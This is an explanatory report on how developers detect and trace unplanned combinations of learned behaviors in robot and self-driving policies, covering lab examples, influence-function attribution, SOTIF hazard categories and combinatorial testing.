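# Finding unplanned compositional behaviors in robots and self-driving cars before and after deployment

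## What an unplanned compositional behavior is and why learned policies produce them

Many robots, and some self-driving cars, run on learned policies. A policy is a program that turns sensor readings and any instructions from a person into actions, such as joint movements for a robot arm or steering and braking for a car. Engineers train a neural network on recorded examples rather than writing the policy's rules by hand, and the network ends up with a range of behavior that nobody listed beforehand. Some of that behavior combines familiar actions in an order that no recorded example contained, or applies a familiar action to a new object. A robot may shake a bag to settle an object inside it, as Generalist, a robotics company, reported of its GEN-1 model in April 2026. A car may swerve around a hazard into a lane that road workers have closed. Developers would like to find such combinations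 before the machine reaches its users, or else soon afterwards, but this is hard because nobody wrote tests for behavior that nobody planned.

### How a policy learns from demonstrations

Training usually starts from demonstrations, which are recorded examples of someone doing a task. For example, an operator steers a robot arm to place a cup on a shelf while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands. Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce such recordings. Its simplest form, behavior cloning, pairs the camera images and instruction at each moment with what the operator did next. Training then adjusts the network until it gives the operator's action a high probability. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this objective equivalently as minimizing the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions.

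A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy built on a network that developers have already trained on images and text. They add a part that outputs motor commands and then train on robot data. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a recent example from the company Physical Intelligence. It has about 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), of which 860 million belong to an "action expert" that produces the movements. Its training objective is, approximately,

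$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data, $o_{t-T:t}$ for the recent observations, $C_t$ for the instruction and anything else in the prompt, and $a_{t:t+H}$ for the next $H$ actions. Training makes the movement that was recorded next as probable as possible, given the recent images and the instruction.

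Roboticists call that stretch of movement an action chunk. In π0.7 a chunk is 50 steps long, and the robot carries out the first 15 or 25 steps before switching to a new chunk. An arm that runs at 50 steps a second therefore starts a new chunk every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, so a five-minute kitchen task takes 600 to 1,000 chunks. Training scores each chunk separately, and no term in the training formula measures whether the chunks in a run together form a task that someone demonstrated.

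### Why the pieces can join in new ways

A rollout is one run of a policy from a starting scene to an end point. During a rollout, the policy chooses each new chunk based on the instruction and recent images, not on which demonstration the previous chunk resembled. Suppose a robot has learned both to unload a dishwasher and to wipe a table. Halfway through unloading, a wet plate drips on the counter, and the camera image looks like a moment from the wiping demonstrations. The most probable next chunk may be a reach for the cloth. No demonstration showed unloading followed by wiping, even though each half-second of motion closely resembles something in the training data.

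There is some evidence that policies really do work in this piecemeal way. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, trained a diffusion policy, a type that produces actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting guess. They gave it 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, one for each of 30 cup positions. Then they put the cup between the old positions, slid it out of the fixed camera's view, and added distractors to the scene, including pictures of a cat and a dog. To measure what came out they used a similarity score,

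$$S = 1 - \frac{d(r,1)}{d(1,2)}$$

where $d(r,1)$ is the average distance between the robot's action sequence and the closest training sequence, and $d(1,2)$ is the distance between that training sequence and the second closest. An exact replay scores 1, and a blend halfway between the two scores 0.5. In every condition the policy almost exactly reproduced one of the training sequences, even when it was looking at the cat. He and colleagues conclude that the policy acts as a lookup table: it finds the training image nearest to the present one and recalls the actions that went with it.

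The network turns each observation into a list of numbers, called the policy embedding, and the "nearest" observations are those whose lists are closest together. The embedding is useful for finding unplanned behavior because it shows which situations the policy treats alike, regardless of how similar they look to a person.

The cup robot had only one task, so it could not borrow behavior from another, and He and colleagues allow that policies trained on much larger datasets may generalize properly instead of recalling. Either way, variety in the training data seems to matter. Ai and colleagues removed the most task-diverse fifth of their robot data and retrained the model. On short tasks with no collected data, it did clearly worse than a model that had lost a random fifth. A plausible explanation is that with more tasks, situations in different demonstrations overlap more often, and a rollout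 can cross from one task to another at each overlap.

However, policies often fail to recombine their skills even when asked to. In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) further trained (fine-tuned) three VLAs on a small set of new demonstrations of putting colored cubes on colored plates. Four cubes and four plates give 16 combinations, but the demonstrations covered only the four with matching colors. In simulation, the models with all their parameters fine-tuned succeeded in 98.8 to 100% of runs with matching colors but only 1.1 to 8.4% of the others, even though the demonstrations had included picking up every cube and placing a cube on every plate. On a real arm, one of the models succeeded in 19 of 20 runs with matching colors and 9 of 60 runs with mismatched colors.

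Results on longer tasks are similarly uneven. *RoboCoach* (2026) chained separately trained skills along four routes left out of training and ran 20 trials on each. Success rates ranged from 15%, for a route that combined pressing a green button with pulling a lamp cord, to 65%, for setting a table and making tea. The baseline, a single VLA, never succeeded.

So a developer cannot assume either that a policy will stay within the demonstrated sequences or that it will combine them sensibly. Both experiments also count only successes at combinations that an experimenter requested, so a low score is weak evidence of how often a policy combines behaviors when nobody asks it to.

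### A working definition

Searching for these behaviors requires a test that gives the same answer when different people apply it. An evaluator first divides a rollout into segments, for instance wherever the robot finishes one recognizable act and starts another. The behavior is *compositional* if each segment is close to some demonstrated segment, but the sequence, or the pairing of an action with an object, appears in no demonstration. It is *unplanned* if no instruction, specification or test called for it. The definition deliberately leaves out whether the behavior is harmful, which is a separate judgment.

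The first condition can go into symbols. Write the segments as $s_1,\dots,s_m$, let $d$ be a measure of distance (in the policy embedding, for example), and choose a threshold $\varepsilon$. Then

$$\min_{x\in\mathcal{D}} d(s_i,x)\le\varepsilon \quad\text{for every } i,$$

while the whole sequence $(s_1,\dots,s_m)$ matches nothing in $\mathcal{D}$.

This definition is close to how roboticists already use the word "compositional". *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026) defines compositional generalization as solving tasks through skill sequences or handoffs absent from the demonstrations, which includes skipping or reordering steps. Yang and colleagues treat a skill as an operation together with its object, such as picking the red cube, and call a combination undemonstrated when all its skills occur in the data but never together. The working definition is wider because it also includes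 new pairings of a familiar action with an object. For example, π0.7 can wipe a pair of headphones, and if no demonstration showed this, it would be a new skill in Yang and colleagues' terms but a new pairing here.

A loose threshold $\varepsilon$ makes everything count as familiar, including crashes, while a tight one makes every rollout count as new, because no two camera images are identical. He et al. use a similar cutoff in a policy they built as an explicit lookup table, which raises a flag when the current image is too far from every training image. *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* points out, in a different context, that a new sequence also creates new starting states for the skills that come later in it. For example, a robot that wipes in the middle of unloading has a damp cloth in its gripper when it returns to the plates, and perhaps no demonstration of handling plates began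 that way. The more unusual the combination, the more likely it is that some of its segments will exceed the threshold.

It is hard to check that no demonstration contains a behavior. Ai and colleagues say their dataset is so large and varied that they cannot definitively tell which tasks are "seen" and which are "unseen". A related skill may appear in the data under another label, or may have occurred incidentally during another task. Their training data also include failed attempts, rollouts of earlier models and videos of people. A careful check has to search all of this data, and it could still miss the behavior.

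### Four hard cases

Suppose a gripper closes a centimeter short of a cup, knocks it over and then gropes about on the table. Cloned policies are prone to this because, as *Physical AI* notes, training covers demonstrated states and not the states that the policy's own errors lead to. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for some tasks, even ones with stable dynamics, a smooth policy without memory makes exponentially larger errors in execution than in training. The groping is an error worth fixing, but it isn't compositional, because it is far from any demonstrated segment and so fails the first condition. The distance measure has to include what the robot sees as well as how it moves, because an arm that misses the cup and moves to the shelf empty is still making a demonstrated movement.

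If someone asks a robot for a task that no demonstration contained, such as putting the blue cube on the green plate, and the robot does it, the behavior is compositional but not unplanned, because an instruction called for it. Vague instructions make it harder to tell whether a behavior was asked for. "Clean up the kitchen" plainly covers wiping the counter, but it may or may not cover throwing away a half-eaten sandwich. Generalist similarly says that success in robotics is "ultimately user-defined" and depends on what the robot should not do as well as what it must do. Someone therefore has to write down what an instruction covers before looking at the rollouts, because otherwise any surprising behavior can be counted as following the instruction.

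Shortcuts learned in training can produce behavior that is unplanned but not compositional. Yang and colleagues describe a "vision shortcut", in which the policy responds to how the scene looks instead of to the instruction. When told to put the blue cube on the green plate, their fine-tuned robot picked up the blue cube and put it on the blue plate, as in the demonstrations. This behavior is unplanned because nobody asked for it, but it isn't compositional because the demonstrations contain exactly this sequence. The definition classifies behaviors by what happened in the rollout, not by their cause, so the same kind of shortcut could produce a compositional behavior in another scene. If the sight of a sponge is enough to start a wiping motion, a robot packing a lunch box next to a sponge may stop packing and wipe.

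The last case, which worries safety engineers most, is two acts that are each safe alone but dangerous in sequence. Suppose a robot lays a dish towel on a cold stove and later turns on the burner under a pot. Each act is safe without the other, so someone who reviews the segments one by one will pass both. The pair fits the definition if no demonstration contained it and nobody asked for it, but a reviewer has to judge the whole sequence to identify the harm. If a user did ask for both acts in that order, the result is just as dangerous but no longer unplanned. Cars have the same problem. ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) gives the example of the parking brake coming on while the automated driving function is active. The standard also notes that several conditions can build up gradually before a hazardous behavior appears.

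### Why a list of combinations does not work

Testing every combination of skills is impractical. A robot with 50 skills has 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs of different skills and 50 × 49 × 48 = 117,600 ordered triples. If a rollout takes a minute, one robot running continuously needs about 82 days to try each triple once. If each step can involve any of 20 objects, the number of triples rises to 117,600 × 20³, or about 941 million, even with the room and lighting fixed. Trying each combination once would also usually miss a behavior that appears in one rollout in a hundred.

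Most of these sequences are impossible or pointless. For example, a robot cannot pour from a jug before picking it up. The relevant number is therefore smaller, perhaps far smaller, but to shorten the list a developer would need to know which sequences the policy can produce, which is what the search is meant to find out. A list of skills also contains only actions that somebody thought to name, and probably nobody would have thought to include shaking a bag to seat an object.

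### Known and unknown, hazardous and harmless

ISO 21448, a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), gives road-vehicle engineers a framework for problems that nobody has listed yet. It covers hazards that arise even when the sensors and computers work as built, because the specification was incomplete or the system's abilities fell short. ISO lists unexpected behavior from a decision-making algorithm among the causes and adds that such causes are especially relevant to machine learning.

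The standard sorts scenarios along two lines, known or unknown and hazardous or not hazardous. A scenario, in this usage, is a starting scene together with the events and other actors that the vehicle meets, and it is hazardous if it causes hazardous behavior. Carried over to behaviors, the grid looks like this:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A robot shakes a bag to settle its contents, and its developers have seen it do so | A car's emergency braking mistakes a road sign for a vehicle, and engineers have documented the fault |
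| **Unknown** | A robot tidies misplaced items on a shelf, and nobody has noticed | A car avoids an obstacle by entering a closed lane, and no test has yet included that layout |

*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) summarizes the goal as making the unknown hazardous set as small as possible. In *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) explain that engineers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and show by statistical testing that the risk of unknown ones is low enough. They also repeat the standard's warning that the size of an area in the grid represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. One common, severe scenario can pose more risk than a thousand rare, mild ones.

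This scheme gives little attention to the unknown harmless cell, which is reasonable for a car maker with a fixed budget. Developers of learned policies have good reasons to examine it anyway. Whether a behavior is harmless depends on the scene. Generalist reports that GEN-1 reaches for falling objects, which is helpful when the object is a washer but could be harmful when it is a kitchen knife or when a person is reaching for it too. The company says that emergent behaviors "can be a strength" and "at times a liability". A harmless surprise also shows that two tasks have a crossing point, and the next rollout through that point may end differently. Users also come to depend on some surprising behaviors, and a developer who never recorded such a behavior has no way to notice when a retrained model loses it.

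### Modular cars and end-to-end robots

ISO 21448 describes a vehicle by a sense-plan-act model, in which one part turns sensor data into a picture of the surroundings, another plans a path and a third steers and brakes. Its test program follows the same division. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the recommended methods for known scenarios as checking individual components, such as the sensing subsystem or the planning algorithms, and then the integrated system. This division makes it possible to look for weaknesses in one component separately, as *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) does for the planning component of a driving system. When a modular car swerves oddly, engineers can ask whether it failed to detect something or planned badly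 around something it had detected.

A robot policy trained end to end has no separate sensing and planning modules. It turns images and an instruction into motor commands without producing a list of detected objects that an engineer could read or correct. The closest substitute is the policy embedding, which can be used to measure distances but not to explain why the policy acted as it did. Engineers therefore can't trace a strange sequence of actions to sensing or planning, and most of the evidence has to come from watching what the policy does.

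Dividing a system into modules does not protect it against bad combinations. ISO uses the term "multiple-point functional insufficiency" for a weakness in one component that leads to hazardous behavior only together with weaknesses in others. Cars and robots also don't fall neatly on opposite sides of the contrast. SimLingo, a driving system, is a VLA that also produces comments on its driving. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) applies the car industry's usual hazard analysis to it and has to consider what dangerous instructions would do in ordinary driving situations, a question that hardly arises for a car that takes no instructions beyond a destination. Among robots, π0.7 can run with a second policy that writes out the current subtask, such as "open the fridge door", and with an image generator that depicts how the scene should look a few seconds later. A person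 can read the subtask and look at the image, so an unexpected subtask is at least visible, but an unexpected movement within a subtask shows only in the motion of the arm.

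## Laboratory reports of behaviors that no demonstration contained

The simplest way to find an unplanned movement is to watch a robot work. The best-described examples come from staff at Physical Intelligence and Generalist, and from entrants in a competition for household robots, who all found them this way. They call all of their cases "emergent", but only those in which the robot did something nobody had asked for count as unplanned under the working definition. In the rest, a person asked for the task and only the demonstrations were missing. The two kinds need to be separated before anyone draws conclusions from them.

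### Tasks that somebody requested

In April 2026, Physical Intelligence published a test in which a robot running π0.7 was told to "load a sweet potato into the air fryer". The company had collected no demonstrations of this task. Scorers gave one point each for opening the fryer, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing the fryer. Ai and colleagues report that the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person coached it through the steps with commands such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The company's earlier models did very poorly even with coaching, because they could not follow the commands well enough.

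Coaching makes the test easier because the person supplies the order of the steps, though the policy still has to carry out each step on an unfamiliar appliance. Ai and colleagues then trained a second policy on the recorded coaching sessions to issue the commands itself. Across five tasks, the robot did about as well with this policy as with a live coach, but the training data now contained the order of the steps in the form of commands. Only the uncoached attempt required the model to come up with the sequence, and that attempt failed partway.

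Some shorter tasks needed no coaching. The robot pressed down the plunger of a French press, scooped rice into a cooker and spun a desk fan, though the company had collected no robot data for any of these. It also moved a plate of food from a microwave to a fridge after training only on moving food from the fridge to the microwave, but it needed generated images of how each stage should look. Ai and colleagues put the success rate at 60 to 80% for unseen tasks or unseen pairings of a task with a robot. The rate is above 90% for many tasks in the training data.

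The laundry test used a familiar task on a new robot. Most of the company's folding data came from a small two-armed robot. Ai and colleagues had π0.7 fold T-shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier, and for which there was no laundry data. They compared it with ten of their most experienced operators, who had an average of 375 hours of practice steering robots but had never folded a shirt with these arms. Each operator had three tries and no warm-up. Success required three well-aligned folds and the top mark for the final result. The operators succeeded in 80.6% of trials, and π0.7, guided by generated images, succeeded in 80%. With only thirty trials, the operators' result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 63 to 90%, so the policy and the operators may be less evenly matched than the two figures suggest.

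The policy also gripped the cloth differently. Operators of the small robot often tilt the gripper to pin the fabric against the table, but on the UR5e arms π0.7 gripped it from straight above, which suits those arms better. Nobody had specified the grip when asking for a folded shirt. A requested task can therefore contain unplanned movements, which an evaluator who records only success or failure will miss.

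Generalist's best-known examples are similar. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, describes fine-tuning the company's model on five minutes of people sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. The experimenters then offered the robot other tools. It used a banana much as it had used the brush, but with a dustpan it lifted the block and dumped it into the bowl. Only the method was new, because the experimenters had chosen the tools and requested the result.

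An operator can also prompt GEN-1.5 with a demonstration, by putting a recording of a task into part of the model's 30-second memory instead of training on it. This gave an average success rate of 59% across ten short tasks. Ten gradient steps (small adjustments of the network's parameters) on five minutes of data per task raised it to 83%. The staff also put two separate recordings into the memory, one of unzipping a pencil pouch and one of taking money out of it. The robot did both tasks in one continuous run, and in between it repositioned itself, changed its grip and corrected errors, with movements that neither recording contained. This finding is weaker than it may sound, because the movements were missing from a few seconds of prompt, but the model's pretraining data very likely contain plenty of regrasping.

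### Actions that nobody requested

The robot's response to a covered bowl is a clearer surprise. Generalist had fine-tuned GEN-1.5 to put a block into a bowl, using five minutes of data and a single gradient step, and the bowl was never covered in those data. When a sheet of paper covered the bowl, the robot lifted it off, put the block in and sometimes laid the paper back on top. Someone presumably put the paper there to see what the robot would do, so removing it comes close to being part of the test, but the task didn't require putting it back.

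Models that Generalist had fine-tuned only to place one block in one bowl sometimes sorted blocks by color or category. This is the clearest example of an unplanned behavior, because sorting does nothing for the assigned task. Generalist calls it a "tendency to organize", but a customer who wanted the blocks mixed would consider it a fault.

Many of the other cases are recoveries from small accidents. When a Lego brick stuck to the robot's fingertips, GEN-1.5 used the other hand to pull it off. Generalist saw GEN-1 respond in three ways when a washer slipped in the gripper while the robot was sorting car parts. The robot set the washer down and picked it up again, wedged it partway into its slot to get a better hold, or brought in the other hand.

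Generalist says such improvisation is more frequent in GEN-1.5 than in GEN-1 and gets stronger with fewer fine-tuning steps. The company guesses that a lightly tuned model stays closer to its pretraining and so keeps a wider repertoire. Ten fine-tuning steps change the model's parameters by less than 0.15%. If the guess is right, two customers who tune the same base model for different lengths of time will see different improvised behaviors, and checking one version will reveal little about the other.

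The BEHAVIOR-1K Challenge, organized at Stanford, tests policies on household chores in a simulated home. *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, by a master's student at the University of Toronto, describes an entry trained on 22 tasks. After failing to grasp an object, the robot backed up, reoriented itself and tried again. It also retried after hitting a door frame, changing its angle first. The author says that no demonstration contained these retries and that the team discovered them only by watching evaluation runs.

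The student reports a final score of 1.78% for the entry, but no entry with that score appears on the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* for 2025. The leaderboard ranks teams by a "Q-score" that gives partial credit for each completed part of a task, and the winner scored about 26%. A robot can evidently retry without getting much done, and the student does not say how many retries worked.

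The winning team, Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025), saw the same thing, which makes the student's account more believable. In *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*, they report that policies trained on one task showed no recovery behavior, while the same design trained on all 50 tasks picked up fallen objects and sometimes reopened a gripper that had closed on nothing. They call recovery a key factor in improving the model, but say that the reopening was rare and made little difference to success. A hand-written rule that opened the gripper whenever it had closed at an unexpected stage roughly doubled success on selected tasks. They describe their report as a competition entry without rigorous comparisons, so the contrast between one task and 50 is suggestive evidence at best.

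### Checking that the data lack a behavior

The way the competition's organizers collected the demonstrations gives unusually good grounds for saying that a behavior was missing from them. Larchenko and colleagues explain that when a human operator failed at a step, the simulation went back to the start of that step, so the recordings left out failures and the recoveries that would have followed. However, *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a report on an entry in the following year's challenge, describes the demonstrations as containing "almost no" recoveries, so a few may have been recorded. Larchenko and colleagues also started from π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model whose own training data may include recoveries. But their single-task policies probably started from π0.5 too, and if so, that earlier training was not enough by itself to produce the behavior.

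The companies have no such guarantee and must search. Physical Intelligence's staff searched by hand for air fryer episodes. Ai and colleagues say that after "a lot of searching" they found two episodes from a home in which a robot closes an air fryer, and footage of a Franka robot arm in DROID, an open collection of robot recordings. They describe these episodes as quite different from what their own robot did. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disputes this, saying that in the DROID clip the arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to the sweet potato task. Together, the episodes cover every step that earned a point except picking up the potato, which is an ordinary grasp.

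Ai and colleagues argue that new skills and new mixtures of old ones have similar practical consequences. That is reasonable for a user who wants a cooked potato, but the difference matters more to a developer trying to anticipate surprises. A good search of the data could have predicted the behavior if the policy was repeating the DROID clip with a different object, but searching for a single matching episode would not have helped if the policy assembled the task from distant pieces of the data.

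Ai and colleagues ruled out one way the solution could have entered the training data. π0.7 trains on recordings of earlier models at work, but the team left out all runs recorded during tests of generalization, so it could not have trained on previous attempts at the air fryer.

Generalist used an automatic method for the sweeping task, a nearest-neighbor language search over 1,891,392 scenes. The company gives no details, but such a search usually starts with a short text description of each scene. A language model turns each description $c_i$ into a list of numbers $e(c_i)$, and does the same with a query $q$ such as "lifting a block with a dustpan". The computer then ranks the scenes by how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

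$$\text{similarity}(q,c_i)=\frac{e(q)\cdot e(c_i)}{\lVert e(q)\rVert\,\lVert e(c_i)\rVert}$$

People look at the scenes with the highest values and judge whether any shows the behavior. This method finds "scooping crumbs with a tray", which shares no important word with the query. A search for exact words fails more easily. For example, Physical Intelligence describes both of its home episodes as closing an air fryer, but their labels spell "airfryer" as one word, and one label mentions only putting the basket on the counter.

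A language search can find only what somebody wrote down. "Clearing the table" may include lifting a napkin off a plate, which is nearly the same movement as lifting paper off a bowl, but that won't be in the description. Generalist doesn't say how long its scenes are. If they covered the half million hours of data it reported for GEN-1, each description would summarize about 16 minutes of activity and would almost always leave out a two-second movement. Adding more scenes would not solve this, because the same kinds of movement would go undescribed each time. Searching by the policy embedding, which can also group rollouts by similarity, would not depend on words, but it would take much more compute.

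A search of robot episodes also cannot reveal what a model learned from web data, which is a problem mainly for π0.7. Its network began as Google's Gemma 3, and both Gemma 3 and the program that generates π0.7's guide images learned from web material. Ai and colleagues think the robot's knowledge of air fryers probably came from both robot episodes and this web material. The problem is smaller for Generalist, which says it trains its models from scratch on recordings of physical activity. Generalist is also suitably cautious, saying that the dustpan and paper behaviors are absent from pretraining "to the best of our knowledge".

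### Tracing a behavior to training episodes

Instead of asking which episodes look similar, a developer can ask which ones made the policy act as it did. The direct test is to remove one demonstration, retrain and see whether the behavior changes, but nobody can afford to do this for thousands of demonstrations. Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, adapted the method to robots. The basic quantity is the effect of one recorded moment, with situation $s$ and action $a$, on an action $a'$ that the policy took in situation $s'$ during a rollout:

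$$\Psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)=-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')^{\top}\,H_\theta^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(s,a;\pi_\theta)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last factor is the gradient of the training error $\ell$, which measures how the error on the recorded moment changes with the parameters $\theta$. The matrix $H_\theta$ describes how strongly the rest of the data constrain the parameters, and its inverse converts the gradient into an estimated shift in the parameters. The first factor converts that shift into a change in the log-probability of the robot's action. A positive result means that the recorded moment made the action more likely. If one of 100 demonstrations has a total influence of 5 on an action, leaving it out would lower the action's log-probability by about 5/100, making the action roughly 5% less likely.

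To find demonstrations that help or hurt performance, Agia and colleagues add up these effects over every pair of moments and count a rollout as +1 if it succeeded and −1 if it failed:

$$\hat\Psi(\xi)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{R(\tau_j)}{L}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau_j}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)$$

Here $\xi$ is a demonstration, $\tau_j$ is one of $m$ rollouts, $R$ is the +1 or −1, and $L$ is the number of steps in a run. The researchers wanted to choose better training data. A developer could trace an unplanned behavior by leaving out $R$ and summing only over the moments of interest, such as the two seconds in which the gripper lifts the paper. The demonstrations with the highest totals would be the likely sources.

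One of their experiments comes close to this use. A robot arm had to pull a book off a shelf, either horizontally or, if another book lay on top, vertically. Both motions were equally common in the demonstrations, but the horizontal pulls mostly had a white background. In tests against white, the policy often pulled horizontally despite a book on top, which then fell, and it succeeded only 44% of the time. Using influence scores and only 25 rollouts, the researchers traced this familiar motion in the wrong setting to the horizontal pulls with a white background. After they filtered the data using the scores and retrained the policy, success rose to 84%. In another experiment, the policy always slid a recycling bin into place, and it failed every time after the researchers shifted the weight inside the bin. Curating the data by influence led the policy to use a pick-and-place method that was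 in the minority in the data, and success rose to between 84% and 88%.

These policies were small, with 120 to 160 demonstrations per task, and Agia and colleagues say the calculation takes about as much computation as training the policy. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made the calculation practical for π0, a VLA with billions of parameters. It compressed the gradients layer by layer and kept only the main directions of variation, which cut the computing time from 8,054.6 to 25.7 GPU-hours. On six real-robot tasks, training on the two-thirds of demonstrations that scored best by this method raised average success from 60% to 68%, while training on a random two-thirds lowered it to 50%.

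The 25.7 GPU-hours covered 9.34 hours of simulated demonstrations, all of them for fine-tuning. If the compute grew in proportion to the data, tracing half a million hours would take about 1.4 million GPU-hours. This limitation is especially serious for unplanned behavior. GEN-1.5 had only five minutes of fine-tuning data for the block task, with no paper over the bowl, so the source of the paper-lifting must lie largely in pretraining, which is currently too large to trace.

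*Quality over Quantity* (2026) uses influence functions slightly differently, to measure how each training sample changes the policy's error on held-out demonstrations. This works for judging data quality, but it can't be applied directly to a behavior that no demonstration contained, because the held-out demonstrations won't contain it either. A developer would have to use the surprising rollout as the test example instead.

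Some of the scores are also open to doubt. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behavior with a known cause in a small language model during reinforcement learning and checked whether tracing methods could find the cause. Much of their apparent success came from confounding factors. A control that ranked training steps only by the size of their gradients, with no information about the behavior, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance and matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three training runs. This result comes from a language model and may not apply to robots, and Agia and colleagues have better evidence than a ranking, since their robots improved after retraining. But a robot developer could easily run a similar test by adding a few demonstrations in which the arm taps the table twice before grasping, training the policy, and checking whether the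 method ranks those demonstrations first when the robot taps.

### A strength and at times a liability

Generalist regards improvisation, along with speed and reliability, as part of what it calls mastery. It also sees improvisation as a possible liability, so it wants better ways to steer models toward what users actually want. The student author is more worried. *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control* argues that the team didn't predict the retries and found them only afterwards, so harmful behaviors could emerge in the same way, and that developers have weak tools for predicting either kind.

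It is hard to dispute that harmful surprises are possible, but it is less clear that they are as likely as helpful ones. Demonstrations mostly show people succeeding at sensible tasks, so pieces of them may tend to combine sensibly, and the published examples fit that idea. However, the competition entries also produced bad combinations. The student's robot would be partway through a doorway when the policy acted as if the door were still closed, tried to open it again and caused a collision. Larchenko and colleagues report that in rare cases their robot drove to the location of a different task. Both failures were familiar actions in the wrong place, and they came from the same kind of mixed training that produced the retries.

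The student's team greatly reduced the first problem by having the robot carry out 50 actions before choosing new ones, instead of choosing again at every step. Success on navigation tasks rose from about 30% to 100%. But the robot reacts more slowly, because it acts without new camera input for about two seconds at a time. Generalist's observation about fine-tuning suggests a similar tradeoff. More fine-tuning might suppress the unrequested sorting, but it might also stop the robot from using its second hand to pull off a stuck brick.

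### What company videos can establish

A video can show that a behavior happened at least once, and it records the movement in far more detail than a written description. If the behavior really was missing from the data, one occurrence is enough to refute a claim that a policy only replays its demonstrations in order. Physical Intelligence also deserves some credit for publishing the failed air fryer attempt next to the successful ones.

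A video is little evidence of how often a behavior occurs. Generalist gives success rates for its ten test tasks but none for the banana, the paper or the sorting, which it says happen "sometimes". A clip of the robot lifting the paper would look the same whether it did so in half of all runs or in one of 200. The clip also doesn't show the other runs, in which the robot may have pushed the bowl off the table. A company that picks its clips has good reason to prefer charming surprises to alarming ones, so a collection of almost entirely harmless examples is weak evidence that harmful ones are rare.

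Longer recordings are more useful because a viewer can count the surprises in a known amount of work. Generalist has published one of GEN-1 sorting car parts for an hour without human help. But the company chose which hour to show and plays it at 50 times normal speed, so a two-second regrasp lasts 0.04 seconds on screen, or about one frame.

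## Stress testing in simulation: covering combinations and searching for likely failures

Developers can run a policy in a simulator for thousands of hours, keep every run and decide what happens in each one, which removes some of the limits of company videos. Stress testing means running a policy this way under many conditions, or deliberately difficult ones, to find failures. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, divides the methods into naive and guided search. In a naive search, testers choose scenarios without regard to earlier results, for instance by sampling them at random or working through combinations of conditions. In a guided search, they use earlier results to choose the next scenario.

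### Covering every pair or triple of conditions

Combinatorial testing is a naive search that starts from a list of factors, each with a few possible values. Suppose a tester cares about the light, the road surface and whether the left lane is open. With two values each, trying every combination takes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 runs, but these four include every pair of values:

| Test | Light | Road | Left lane |
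|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Open |
| 2 | Day | Wet | Closed |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Closed |
| 4 | Night | Wet | Open |

Any two columns of the table contain all four combinations of their values, which makes it a two-way, or pairwise, covering array. A *t*-way covering array includes every combination of values for every choice of *t* factors. If a car enters the closed lane whenever it is dark, test 3 will reveal the fault. If it does so only when the road is also wet, none of the four tests will reveal it, because none combines darkness, a wet road and a closed lane.

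The saving is much larger with more factors. With $k$ factors of $v$ values each, the number of *t*-way combinations is

$$\binom{k}{t}\,v^{t}$$

If a system has $k$ inputs with $v$ possible values each, there are $\binom{k}{t}v^t$ ways to choose $t$ inputs and set their values. Each test covers $\binom{k}{t}$ of these combinations, so covering them all takes at least $v^t$ tests. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 inputs of 10 values each, which has 10²⁰ possible settings. Covering every pair takes at least 100 tests, and one software tool did it with 180. Covering every four-way combination takes at least 10,000 tests, and about 20,000 in practice. Finding the smallest possible set of tests is NP-hard, which means that no fast general method is known, so the tools produce a reasonably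 small set instead.

### How many conditions a fault needs

Small values of *t* are enough only if most faults depend on few conditions. Kuhn and colleagues collected evidence that this is true of ordinary software. In 109 recalls of medical devices, tests of all pairs would have detected 97% of the faults, and the most complicated fault needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures. No failure in the software they reviewed, which included a large NASA data system, needed more than six conditions.

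The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this pattern the "interaction rule". NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends testing all four-way to six-way combinations, though it notes that this does not guarantee finding every defect. For self-driving cars, NIST's *Autonomous Systems* suggests covering five-way to seven-way combinations. Its example is a fatal crash involving a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. If each of those four factors had four possible values, there would be 256 combinations, and the smallest set of tests that covers every pair of values would include only 16 of them.

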